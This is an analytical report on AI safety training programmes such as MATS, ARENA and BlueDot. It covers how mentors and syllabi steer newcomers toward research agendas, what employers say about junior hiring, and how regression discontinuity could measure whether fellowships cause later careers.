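|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Agent foundations and related theory | 15 | 6 | 40% |
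| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Interpretability researchers were the largest group of applicants but had the lowest acceptance rate, which fits MATS's plan to reduce their share. Half of the advisers worked on interpretability, so they probably weren't hostile to it. They may have given its applicants lower marks because they knew the area well, or MATS may have used its discretion over applicants with marks between 5 and 7 to favour other fields. Outsiders can't tell which, because MATS promised to keep individual ratings confidential.

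Several commenters wanted to know who the advisers were. MATS first kept the names private so that advisers could give honest ratings without fear of a backlash, and compared the process to anonymous peer review. A critic replied that MATS's published statistics about the advisers weren't enough to judge the process, and that peer review wasn't anonymous for most of the history of science. MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisers. They included Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Marius Hobbhahn, who have all been MATS mentors.

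Established mentors are well placed to judge new ones, but they may also prefer research that resembles their own. The risk is greater for small fields. Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, and MATS gave extra weight to specialists' ratings when filling places in neglected areas, so one person's opinion could strongly influence the selection. For summer 2025, MATS added five advisers, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who study how AI systems could cooperate.

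### Why newcomers end up on the same agendas

A syllabus could steer people just by showing them one agenda in more detail than the others. O'Rourke and McDougall think the abundance of teaching material, including ARENA's own, partly explains why mechanistic interpretability is so popular with newcomers. They know the field well, but they didn't measure this effect.

The projects at the end of their 2023 bootcamp fit this explanation. Of the four that the organisers singled out, three looked inside models. One tried to find where a maze-solving network had gone wrong about its goal, one traced how information moves through a language model, and one searched a model's internal activity for signs of truthfulness. The fourth bypassed chatbots' safeguards by having them play a character. But most participants had also discussed their projects with Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher,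 whose advice may have mattered as much as the syllabus.

Other evidence suggests a syllabus has less influence. Some participants left the same bootcamp more interested in governance, which was not one of its chapters. In summer 2026, 18 of ARENA's 26 participants said their career goals had changed at least partly, and four said they had changed significantly, but ARENA doesn't report the new goals.

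Close contact with an agenda can also put people off. Jay Bailey, the software engineer who studied on a grant, took Nanda's interpretability training course in the winter of 2022–23. He told Rocket and colleagues that the course had helped him work out whether he wanted to stay in the field, and he later decided he didn't. Another trainee, who took the course the following summer, finished it eager to do more and was still following the research closely almost a year later.

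No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a syllabus. BlueDot could run one fairly easily, because it already teaches many small groups and collects their projects. It could randomly assign half the groups a second session on interpretability and the rest a second session on control, then compare the projects each half chose. If the topics hardly differed, organisers could worry less about the balance of their reading lists.

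Courses could also steer people through the skills they teach. Applicants to Nanda in 2023 had to spend about ten hours working on an open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show what they had done. Anybody could prepare for this with ARENA's free exercises. David Dalrymple, another mentor that winter, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance. Neither BlueDot nor ARENA teaches these systems, so fewer newcomers could have given a good answer.

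The analysis of MATS's summer 2026 applications confirms that streams look for different skills. MATS scored applicants on several skills and estimated how each score affected their chance that a stream would rank them. Among applicants with otherwise equal scores, an increase of one standard deviation in maths roughly tripled the odds with interpretability streams. With control and oversight streams it made little difference, while the same increase in software engineering raised the odds by about 60%. (The text claims that control streams strongly disfavoured maths, but the table shows a slightly positive effect.)

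These estimates are imprecise because interpretability streams ranked only 41 people, but they suggest that short courses explain only a small part of the sorting by skill. People learn little mathematics in a five-week bootcamp, so an applicant's degree probably matters more. ARENA gives people practice in programming, which control streams seem to value too.

Mentors can determine the research agenda more directly, by deciding what fellows work on. In the winter 2023–24 round, mentors most commonly shaped their scholars' projects, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. Some scholars welcomed the direction, including one who told Rocket and colleagues that working alone would have led to much less valuable research. Another, whose mentor knew the project only at a high level, liked the intellectual freedom but would have liked more help.

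Mentors differ in how much of the research agenda they let fellows choose. In MATS's *autumn 2026* program, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks say they will assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. A biosecurity mentor offers "wide latitude" and welcomes ideas the mentor hasn't considered. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows can pitch their own, and everyone has about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Fellows in that stream still choose mostly from projects that Anthropic's researchers want to do.

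The best evidence that mentors influence the choice of agenda comes from MATS, which decided to take fewer interpretability mentors and within a year had cut the share of scholars in that field from 44% to 23%. Interpretability researchers had submitted more mentor applications than any other group, so mentors in the field weren't in short supply.

Newcomers still seem interested in interpretability. In summer 2026, about 600 people applied to at least one of MATS's eight interpretability streams, and a similar number applied to at least one of its 13 control and oversight streams. The interpretability streams ranked 6.8% of their applicants, compared with 9.4% for control and oversight. These figures exclude Nanda's stream, which would add to the number of people who wanted to do interpretability.

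Fellows also have a say in which stream they join. MATS compares applying to its streams to applying to PhD supervisors, and lets people apply to as many as they like in the tracks where they have advanced. For summer 2026, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* found that 37% of the 108 people who accepted a place got their first choice of stream and 61% got one of their top three. Another 17% had no recorded preference for the stream they joined, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Of the 90 who had ranked the stream they joined, 73% had placed it in their top three.

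These figures probably overstate how freely people choose, because applicants could rank only the streams MATS offered. Some may also have ranked a well-known mentor first and cared less about the agenda. Applicants also seem fairly flexible, since many applied to streams they hadn't mentioned in the first stage, and some of those streams ranked them.

Job prospects may explain some of the preferences. Before a career fair in early 2024, 23 scholars told MATS which organisations they most wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the comments on Rocket and colleagues' report, Kidd explained that most scholars were working on agendas for which these companies had world-leading teams. A commenter who works in AI policy thought that some people also chose an agenda because they wanted to work at the companies.

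The commenter also argued that scholars' interests resulted from MATS's own choices, because it picked both the mentors and the scholars. Kidd had already pointed out that scholars had got through a very competitive selection to work on a particular agenda. Such people will naturally want to continue it. Nanda replied in the same discussion that, in his experience, scholars often stay in the field they worked on at MATS, but not always.

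At MATS, at least, the number of places available for an agenda seems to determine how many people work on it. Who gets those places depends mostly on applicants' interests and skills. Courses have no mentors to assign, and their influence is harder to see. They may influence the choice of agenda largely by making some agendas look easier to enter.

Rejected applicants may also stay with an agenda. In winter 2023–24, Nanda accepted 30 people for his training course, and ten of them went on to the main programme. Another 14 took part knowing that they couldn't progress. So about 34 people learned interpretability without getting a place in the main programme, and MATS's figures for its scholars don't include them. Some presumably carried on with interpretability elsewhere.

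### Too many people in too few fields?

Critics argue that the training system leads newcomers to crowd into a few agendas and adopt their mentors' views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that research gathers in a few clusters and ideas don't get enough scrutiny because funders, researchers and trainees often know one another and work in the same few buildings. Transformer has ties to the field too, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds some of the training programmes.

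Mechanistic interpretability is the article's main example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of funders close to them. Some university researchers in language processing complain that the newcomers ignore mainstream work and rediscover existing methods. A fellow whose mentor doesn't know the older literature could easily do the same.

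Students can also influence their supervisors. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics into mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." If they are right, a popular course could change what professors work on, and those professors would then train more students in the same field.

Transformer also reports on researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They warn that a close-knit group of authors who already expect AI to go wrong may read too much into a model's behaviour. They still consider the risk serious and want more careful research on it.

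It is harder to show that fellows inherit views from their mentors, because no programme seems to have asked both groups the same questions before and after a fellowship. A fellow and a mentor who agree at the end may have agreed at the start. In summer 2026, for example, MATS's mentors favoured applicants who ranked AI risks in an order close to a reference list, which suggests that selection already favours people with the usual views.

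MATS has tried to get scholars to think about the field beyond their own projects. In winter 2023–24 it ran seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is and which research deserves priority, and the typical scholar went to four. About 57% told Rocket and colleagues they would have preferred fewer, and MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in. Fellows with about ten weeks to produce results understandably put their project first, but those with the narrowest view of the field may be the most likely to skip optional discussions.

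There are reasons to accept some crowding. In Transformer's article, an independent researcher who had recently been vetting applicants says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. Marius Hobbhahn says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, which makes the slow checks of academic publishing a significant drawback. Beginners also learn faster in an area with good exercises and experienced supervisors, and can often use those skills elsewhere.

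A programme that wants to broaden may also be unable to find the mentors. In summer 2023, MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring. For the following rounds, it contacted 25 and heard back from seven. The commenter who works in AI policy, and admitted a bias towards it, urged MATS to seriously consider becoming more like ERA. Kidd replied that other fellowships were already using many of the potential mentors, and the commenter agreed that governance mentors might be harder to find.

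MATS grew from 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 to 57 in summer 2025, and planned for 100 mentors and about 120 fellows in summer 2026. No single mentor now has much effect on the overall mix of research agendas, though many mentors share a stream, and a hundred who think alike would add little variety.

AI Safety Camp's open call produces more varied projects, but critics doubt their quality. One funder judged the 2023 project leaders much weaker than earlier ones and considered funding only the few projects that looked promising. Another critic pointed out that people have often struggled to pick useful directions in alignment without experiments to guide them. Linsefors replied that participants are adults who can read a project plan and decide for themselves whether to join. One participant in an earlier camp regretted joining and thought they could have learned more by doing something else,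 but Linsefors regularly meets alumni who found the camp useful.

I think the camp's approach suits beginners who can give a few hours a week better than people working on one project for a year. A volunteer who spends a few months on an unpromising idea loses little, and might discover that it is better than established researchers thought. Much more is lost when a fellow or mentor spends time on a bad idea, so MATS has good reason to be choosy. I would worry more if every programme used the same advisers.

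Training many people for one agenda is risky because employers may change their priorities. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits sooner (Jack Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

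People who learned interpretability for the older goal won't have to start again, because they can still build a transformer, run experiments on it and find out which parts of a model affect its answers. ARENA's summer 2026 course also taught newer methods such as activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity.

MATS roughly halved interpretability's share of its scholars in a year by choosing different mentors. Fellows who have specialised for longer will find it harder to adjust to such changes. Someone who spent that year writing papers on how to fully explain a neural network has a publication record in a field that one of its leading employers now considers less urgent.

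## What employers say about the supply of newcomers

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research about what they want from newcomers. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, nonprofit and for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Teichman asked mostly about technical work and did fewer interviews about governance.

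### Too few people to supervise beginners

Teichman found that many talented juniors are entering the field, but organisations lack the senior researchers to supervise them. One senior person can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organisation may not create another post even when it has the money. Employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision, which rules out most beginners. Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

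These employers give the most weight to having worked with an applicant or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications. This helps fellows, whose mentors have watched them work for months. But employers often found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

Employers also liked the idea of each fellow finishing the program with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. Employers may not learn much more from a longer form, though, because the four scores that MATS mentors already give contain little more information than a single score would.

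Teichman calls the findings a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees agreed with each one. MATS also benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring, and it invites donations at the end of the report. The reported shortage of supervisors is easier to believe because it is awkward for MATS, whose graduates need supervisors.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found something similar. The hiring managers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks from AI. Some of them may also have spoken to Teichman, since the field is small.

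*Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes entry-level jobs as practically impossible for entry-level people to get. One commenter said there wasn't enough money for more jobs, while another thought money was plentiful and mentors were scarcer. Extra donations can create jobs if money is the limit, but they may mostly leave organisations competing for the same few senior people if the limit is supervision.

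### AI and the junior jobs

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to raise hiring standards. Experienced engineers can tell when AI-written code is badly designed and correct it. Junior engineers more often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who could choose good research directions and manage AI systems.

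At the time, employers mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. MATS co-leader Ryan Kidd wrote in November 2025 that the programme mostly places people as Iterators. It may therefore be training many of its fellows for the work that employers expect AI to take over first.

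A reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up. MATS hadn't formally checked, but replied that the types of researcher still seemed right and the emphasis was shifting. The newer predictions come from people who were using the AI tools of late 2025, so they may already underestimate the pace of change.

### Vacancies in 2026

Job adverts are a partial check on what employers say in interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four of them (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, because they had a word such as "intern" or "junior" in the title or asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had an explicitly senior title.

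The true share of junior jobs could be higher. About half of the adverts gave no sign of seniority, and some of those jobs may suit beginners. A one-day count also over-represents jobs that take a long time to fill. If an organisation advertises ten junior jobs for two weeks each and ten senior jobs for 20 weeks each over a year, it will have ten times as many senior adverts as junior ones on an average day. But AIS Hiring Snapshot points out that employers fill many senior jobs without advertising them, which would inflate the junior share.

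Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for alignment, evaluations and related work, measured how long 500 adverts stayed on employers' own sites. The median was 46 days overall and 41 days for alignment and interpretability jobs, so those jobs don't seem unusually hard to fill. Adverts for post-training work, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, lasted 19 days. Hannay thinks employers usually already had candidates for the post-training jobs, though a rush of good applicants could also explain the shorter time.

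An advert can disappear because the employer filled the job, withdrew it or changed its website. Hannay also left out adverts that were still open, so the true times may be longer. The figures combine junior and senior jobs, though separate figures would be more useful here.

The largest count, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026), uses three years of adverts, up to March 2026, from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The board tags each advert with the main skills it requires.

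| Type of job | Adverts | Tagged research | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 229 | 86% | Research |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | Policy (55%) |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | Research |
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | Information security (49%) |
| Leadership, all employers | 349 | 9% | Management (52%) |

Across the whole board, 1,571 adverts had the research tag, or about 520 a year. That is at most about a quarter of the number of research fellows expected in 2026. The current number of adverts is probably above the three-year average, since 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that monthly AI-related adverts rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024. Even twice the average would be at most about half the number of fellows.

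Some fellows are students who don't need a job yet, some jobs never appear on the board, and one advert can lead to several hires. But many of the research adverts are for policy work or for people with more experience than a new fellow has. So junior researchers probably outnumber the jobs they could get.

Job adverts show what employers want, but not which jobs they struggle to fill. In late April 2026, Weronika Żurek also reviewed publications on AI safety hiring from roughly the previous three years. Żurek concluded that the field was short of senior researchers, research managers, grantmakers and experienced operations staff. It also seemed to need more security specialists and more people with both technical and policy knowledge. Żurek suspected a shortage of leaders but found no systematic data on it, and found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

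Żurek acknowledged that there was almost no public information on what governance organisations need and no reliable recent estimate of how many people work on AI safety. Much of the evidence came from a few sources, especially MATS, Kidd and staff at Coefficient Giving. Żurek also relied on Teichman's interviews and BlueDot's research, so the review's similar conclusion about senior researchers adds little new evidence.

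### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that the hardest people to find were generalists, who run programmes, manage projects, recruit staff, make grants or start organisations. They estimated that fellowships for this work would have about 300 fellows that year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in research fellowships.

They also estimated that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research, so the two supplies may be about the same relative to the number of people already in each kind of job.

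Their figures on applicants are better evidence. They say, based on their own experience and reports from other organisations, that a research advert often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research advert may attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. Those requirements include strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety, so an excellent manager from another industry could fail to qualify.

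Employers disagree about how much that knowledge matters. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws on seven interviews and one written response, mostly from governance and field-building organisations. Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that professional judgment takes years to develop. A commenter doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring.

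Most of these organisations usually hired generalists through personal connections. One small research organisation, which had filled its latest operations job through a referral, said it had no serious shortage. So an organisation with good contacts may find hiring easy while capable outsiders can't get hired.

In a later round of interviews, one organisation reported 670 applications for a special projects job. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in a typical round looked ready for the next stage, far more than zero to five. But another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Employers may disagree partly because they judge whether somebody is qualified at different stages of hiring.

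Kairos and Constellation had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were launching the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. It began in June 2026, and they hoped to place most job-seeking residents within a year of its end. Kairos has since called the first cohort successful, but it is too early to know how many will find jobs.

Christopher Clay, who used LinkedIn to trace fellows' careers, argued in 2025 that the pipeline focused too heavily on researchers. Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for work other than research, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Someone who just misses a research fellowship might be outstanding at advocacy or government work, but the pipeline encourages them to keep applying for research.

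Clay also thought employers favoured former researchers for management jobs because a research fellowship made them look more committed. Someone with long experience of hiring replied that they would choose a MATS alumnus over a technology manager with a business degree because they could teach a researcher to manage people, but couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and Clay said the reply had changed his mind.

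Another commenter suggested that beginners find operations jobs hard to get because bad operations work can damage the whole organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. If so, employers may not want many more junior generalists either, and a new fellowship would help only if it gave participants enough experience for employers to trust them.

### When one newcomer displaces another

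Suppose an organisation can supervise two new juniors this year, and 30 applicants could do the work. A fellowship trains one more person, who gets one of the jobs. The fellowship can report a placement, but the organisation still has two juniors. The field gains only the difference between the new person's work and what the person they displaced would have done in the job, plus any useful work the displaced person does instead.

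Displacement matters less where employers can't fill a job. If the only suitable candidate for head of operations comes from a fellowship, the field gains almost everything that person does. A placement in a hard-to-fill role may therefore be worth more than several in junior research.

Programmes can also create jobs. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, Kidd (2023) responded to the worry about too few jobs by citing three alumni who had started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, that could hire others. Kidd added that alumni who returned to universities or industry might gain skills for a later alignment job.

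By November 2025, Kidd was more worried about the field's ability to absorb people. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he estimated that the number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year, while applications to be a MATS mentor were growing by 50% and applications to be a fellow were growing even faster. He wanted the field to encourage more founders, but acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest as a founder himself.

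New organisations also need experienced staff, so they may take supervisors from existing ones. A critic in the comments objected that many young founders would end up selling training environments to the AI companies and make matters worse. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. The critic expected many more such start-ups, because selling training environments had only recently become very profitable.

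Even when a programme adds no jobs, it can make it easier for employers to find good people. At five minutes each, 670 applications take about 56 hours to read, before any interviews or work tests. A trusted mentor's reference could save much of that time and help the employer avoid a bad hire. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several of the leaders surveyed recommended the same few programmes for gaining skills, which suggests that employers value them.

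The work of selection shifts from employers to the fellowships, which have to read the applications. SPAR received 6,000 applications for a recent round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. But several employers can use the results of one selection. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database where employers could search for candidates among programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information.

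If screening is the main benefit of a full fellowship, it is an expensive way to screen people. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Fellowships are easier to justify when they also teach people to work with less supervision, because a senior researcher could then take on more people. Employers could help show how often this happens by recording, for each new hire, whether they had another suitable candidate and how much supervision the new hire needed.

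## Whether the programmes cause the careers that follow them

Employers can say whether they had another good candidate for a job, but not what the person they hired would have done without a fellowship. Programmes usually ask their alumni, who can only guess. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, checked whether 17 of them had published better evidence than these guesses.

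### The audit of 17 programmes

The 17 programmes included AI Safety Camp, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, MATS, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live page. Her audit covers only published information, and some programmes may have more.

None of the 17 programmes had published results for any comparison group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began, so each could have picked whichever measure turned out best. By Thomas-Walters's count, at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

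She mainly worries that keen applicants, such as the 30% in MATS's 2024 survey who would have attended without a stipend, would most likely have entered alignment research anyway. If so, a high placement rate mostly shows that the programme is good at spotting such people. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, similarly argued in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers will "never know the counterfactual". A comparison group can still show the average difference for a whole cohort, though not what any one person would have done without the course.

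Alumni surveys can't establish whether a programme caused the careers that followed, however carefully it runs them, because someone who got a job after a fellowship can't know what would have happened without it. The analysis of MATS's 2025 survey therefore presents what alumni say about the programme's influence as their own view, not as a controlled estimate.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment on a very small budget, while BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, advertised a placement rate without giving a method. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested in the comments that the camp was struggling to raise money and needed to persuade donors, while better-funded programmes had little reason to pay for an assessment. If he is right, funders could get much better evidence by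 asking for it. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how its grantees track outcomes.

### Kidd's case for MATS

In his reply to the audit, Kidd said that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason they get there. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He also argued that these people must gain something from MATS, because anyone with a better option would have taken that instead. A full-time job at a leading safety organisation carries more prestige, so the people who choose MATS presumably don't have such an offer yet.

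This is a good reason to think that fellows benefit, but it doesn't show by how much. Thomas-Walters answered that speed is easy to measure, because an evaluator can look up when each person started their first job in the field. But an evaluator who only checks who has a job at 18 months, the point Thomas-Walters suggests, could miss a difference in speed. Suppose every fellow starts a safety job nine months after the admission decision and every near miss (an applicant rejected just below the admission threshold) starts one after 17 months. At 18 months everyone has a job, so the fellowship seems to have had no effect. After three years, counting the months each person had worked in the field would show the eight months the fellowship saved.

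Kidd objected most strongly to another commenter's proposal that MATS draw lots among its best applicants for one round and follow both the winners and the losers. Mentors, whom Kidd calls MATS's main client, choose the fellows. They are unpaid volunteers, and the best want to work only with the best applicants. Strong mentors also seem much rarer than strong fellows. A lottery that gave them people they hadn't chosen could waste their time or drive them away. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks "every MATS cohort counts".

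He added that the results would come too late to be useful, because MATS's most valuable outcomes take 6 to 18 months to appear. Even the commenter who proposed the lottery thought an evaluator might need to follow people for three to five years.

Thomas-Walters replied that the shortage of time is a reason to use old records. An evaluator who looks up past applicants doesn't have to randomise anything, give a mentor an unwanted fellow or make any cohort worse. Nor does the evaluator have to wait, since people who narrowly missed a place in summer 2024 have already had two years to find another way into the field.

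MATS has also done part of the work by analysing its selection process, using application data from five cohorts and a record of what alumni published. Extending the publication search to the applicants who came closest to getting in would take some effort, but much less than starting from nothing. MATS would have to address data protection first, because people who applied for a fellowship didn't necessarily agree to become research subjects. Thomas-Walters suggests asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal basis for the study, and adding a consent box to future application forms.

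The commenter who proposed the lottery pointed out that a programme using old records could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. One remedy suggested in the discussion was to publish the outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data. Ideally, the person deciding what counts as an AI safety job wouldn't know who had been a fellow.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hasn't published the investigations. He thought Coefficient Giving's staff might evaluate MATS better than an independent evaluator could, because judging AI safety research takes detailed technical knowledge. Experts disagree even about whether training models on human feedback has made AI safer. The outcome that matters most, a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed in time, and the measures that can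 be observed may be misleading.

Several people disagreed. One argued that a grantmaker compares possible grants rather than measuring what would have happened without MATS. Another wanted Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough estimates for its largest grants. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be better than an internal one, and said he would fund such a team himself if it weren't a conflict of interest.

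The unpublished investigations may well be good, but applicants, other donors and other programmes can't learn from them or check them. People also disagree about what counts as a good outcome, but that isn't a reason to do without a comparison group. Someone who thinks jobs at frontier labs are harmful could count them among fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place as easily as someone who thinks they are useful.

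One commenter thought that programmes obviously work and needn't test whether they cause their participants' later careers. The commenter wanted them to hire a good product manager instead, and reward that person for improving some short-term measure. But the easiest way to improve most such measures is to admit people who would have succeeded anyway.

No programme in the audit seems to have published a comparison since it appeared, and ML4Good's is still only an aim.

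### How regression discontinuity works

Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design, a standard social science method for cases where a score decides who gets something. An applicant who scored 95 probably differs in many ways from one who scored 40. But if the cutoff was 80, an applicant who got in with 81 is probably much like one who was rejected with 79.

The evaluator first lines up the applicants by score and marks the cutoff. The next step is to check that people just above and just below it looked alike before the decision, for example in their earlier publications. Then the evaluator looks up what everybody is doing now, in the same way for both groups, and subtracts:

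effect = average outcome just above the cutoff − average outcome just below it

The table shows an invented example with equal numbers of people in each row.

| Score | Decision | Working in the field after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 75 | Rejected | 35% |
| 75 to 80 | Rejected | 40% |
| 80 to 85 | Admitted | 60% |
| 85 to 90 | Admitted | 65% |

The gap between everyone admitted and everyone rejected is 25 percentage points, and the gap between the two middle rows is 20. Among people who got the same decision, results improve by five points with each higher row of scores, so part of the 20 is still a selection effect. To remove it, the evaluator fits a line to the results on each side of a score of 80 and extends both lines to 80. They reach 57.5% and 42.5% there, so the estimated effect is 15 points.

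The method works best when landing just above the cutoff is largely a matter of luck. It often seems to be, since in Lawrence Chan's data a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers often changed by more than a point out of ten over time. The method fails if reviewers know the cutoff and nudge a favourite over it, or if they read the applications and then set the cutoff at a natural gap in quality. The commenter who has rated applicants for ML4Good said that programmes sometimes admit everyone who meets an absolute standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. That alone wouldn't invalidate the comparison, and the commenter expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

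MATS is harder to evaluate using an admissions cutoff, because each stream ranks its own applicants rather than admitting them by a single shared score. For summer 2026, MATS used an automated score to decide which empirical applicants could apply to streams, but the streams almost never ranked people who had only just cleared it. People just above and just below that cutoff therefore had almost no chance of becoming fellows, so comparing them wouldn't show the fellowship's effect. MATS would do better to compare the last person each stream admitted with the first person that stream left out.

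### How many people a comparison needs

Even a perfect comparison can miss a real effect if it covers too few people. Take the simplest version, which compares *n* fellows with *n* near misses and ignores the differences in their scores. If a share *p* of people work in the field, the smallest gap the study can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

"Reliably" here means with an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If 60% to 80% of people in the two groups work in the field, *p* is about 0.7. With 60 people in each group, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect is then about 23 percentage points.

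That is a very large effect for a three-month programme. Suppose that 45 of the 60 fellows (75%) and 39 of the 60 near misses (65%) work in the field. The gap is ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 26, so the fellowship might have had no effect, or it might be the reason that a quarter of its fellows are in the field.

A regression discontinuity design needs even more people, because it has to estimate a trend on each side of the cutoff as well as the gap between them. If scores are spread evenly over the range the evaluator uses, fitting a straight line to each side roughly doubles the smallest detectable gap.

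| People in each group | Simple comparison | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 points | 47 points |
| 120 | 17 points | 33 points |
| 300 | 10 points | 21 points |
| 1,200 | 5 points | 10 points |

LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 people a round, could never do this alone. MATS could manage the simple version, comparing fellows with waitlisted applicants. In summer 2026 it had about 120 fellows and put about 63 other applicants on its waiting list, enough to detect a gap of about 20 percentage points. Five rounds of that size would reduce this to about nine points, and MATS now runs three rounds a year. The comparison would probably overstate MATS's effect, though, since mentors presumably preferred the people they admitted.

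Thomas-Walters would like several programmes to pool their data. They would first have to agree on what counts as working in AI safety, and the combined result wouldn't show which programmes were better than others. A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that an evaluator might run a study that was too small, find no significant effect and conclude that a good programme didn't work. Another commenter replied that this would be misreading the result. Publishing the whole range of plausible effects, such as the −6 to 26 above, would make that mistake less likely.

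### What near misses do next

Near misses can reapply and become fellows in a later round, and about 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Others join a different fellowship. An evaluator who drops all of them from the comparison group will be left with the least persistent near misses, which will make the programme look better than it is. Keeping them in is fairer, but the study then measures how much the programme adds to whatever near misses do instead.

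Suppose a fellowship raises someone's chance of working in the field from 50% to 70%, and half of the near misses get into another fellowship that is just as good. On average, 60% of the near misses will end up in the field, so the study will find an effect of 10 percentage points instead of 20. The smaller figure is closer to what a donor needs to know when deciding whether to fund this fellowship in addition to the others, but it is much too low as an estimate of how much a fellowship helps compared with none. If every programme ran the same study, each could report a small effect even though together they had brought many people into the field.

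Rejection can also distort the result in the other direction. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that a rejection can put people off AI safety entirely, and that many organisations send near misses the same letter as other rejected applicants. If some near misses give up because of that letter, a study that compares them with fellows will count the harm done by rejection as a benefit of admission.

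### Do the strongest fellows gain the most or the least?

A discontinuity design estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff. It can't show what MATS did for a fellow whom every mentor wanted, because no comparable applicants were rejected.

The same commenter thought this was a serious limitation, because a study of the 15th and 16th candidates would leave out most of what the organisers care about. If the best three people in a group often have more impact than all the others combined, a bootcamp runs mostly for their sake. It admits the others partly because nobody knows exactly who the best three will be.

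Thomas-Walters thought programmes might instead have the largest effect on whether borderline applicants enter the field. The most impressive applicants are the most likely to get a job in AI safety without help, so a programme deserves less of the credit for their careers, valuable as those careers may be.

Both may be right, because they are talking about different quantities. Suppose a fellowship is the deciding factor for 25% of borderline fellows but only 5% of the strongest. If one of the strongest does 20 times as much valuable work as a borderline fellow, admitting the stronger person adds four times as much on average. If they do only three times as much, admitting the borderline fellow adds more. Nobody has good estimates of either number. The calculation also leaves out speed, and getting an outstanding researcher started a year earlier could be very valuable.

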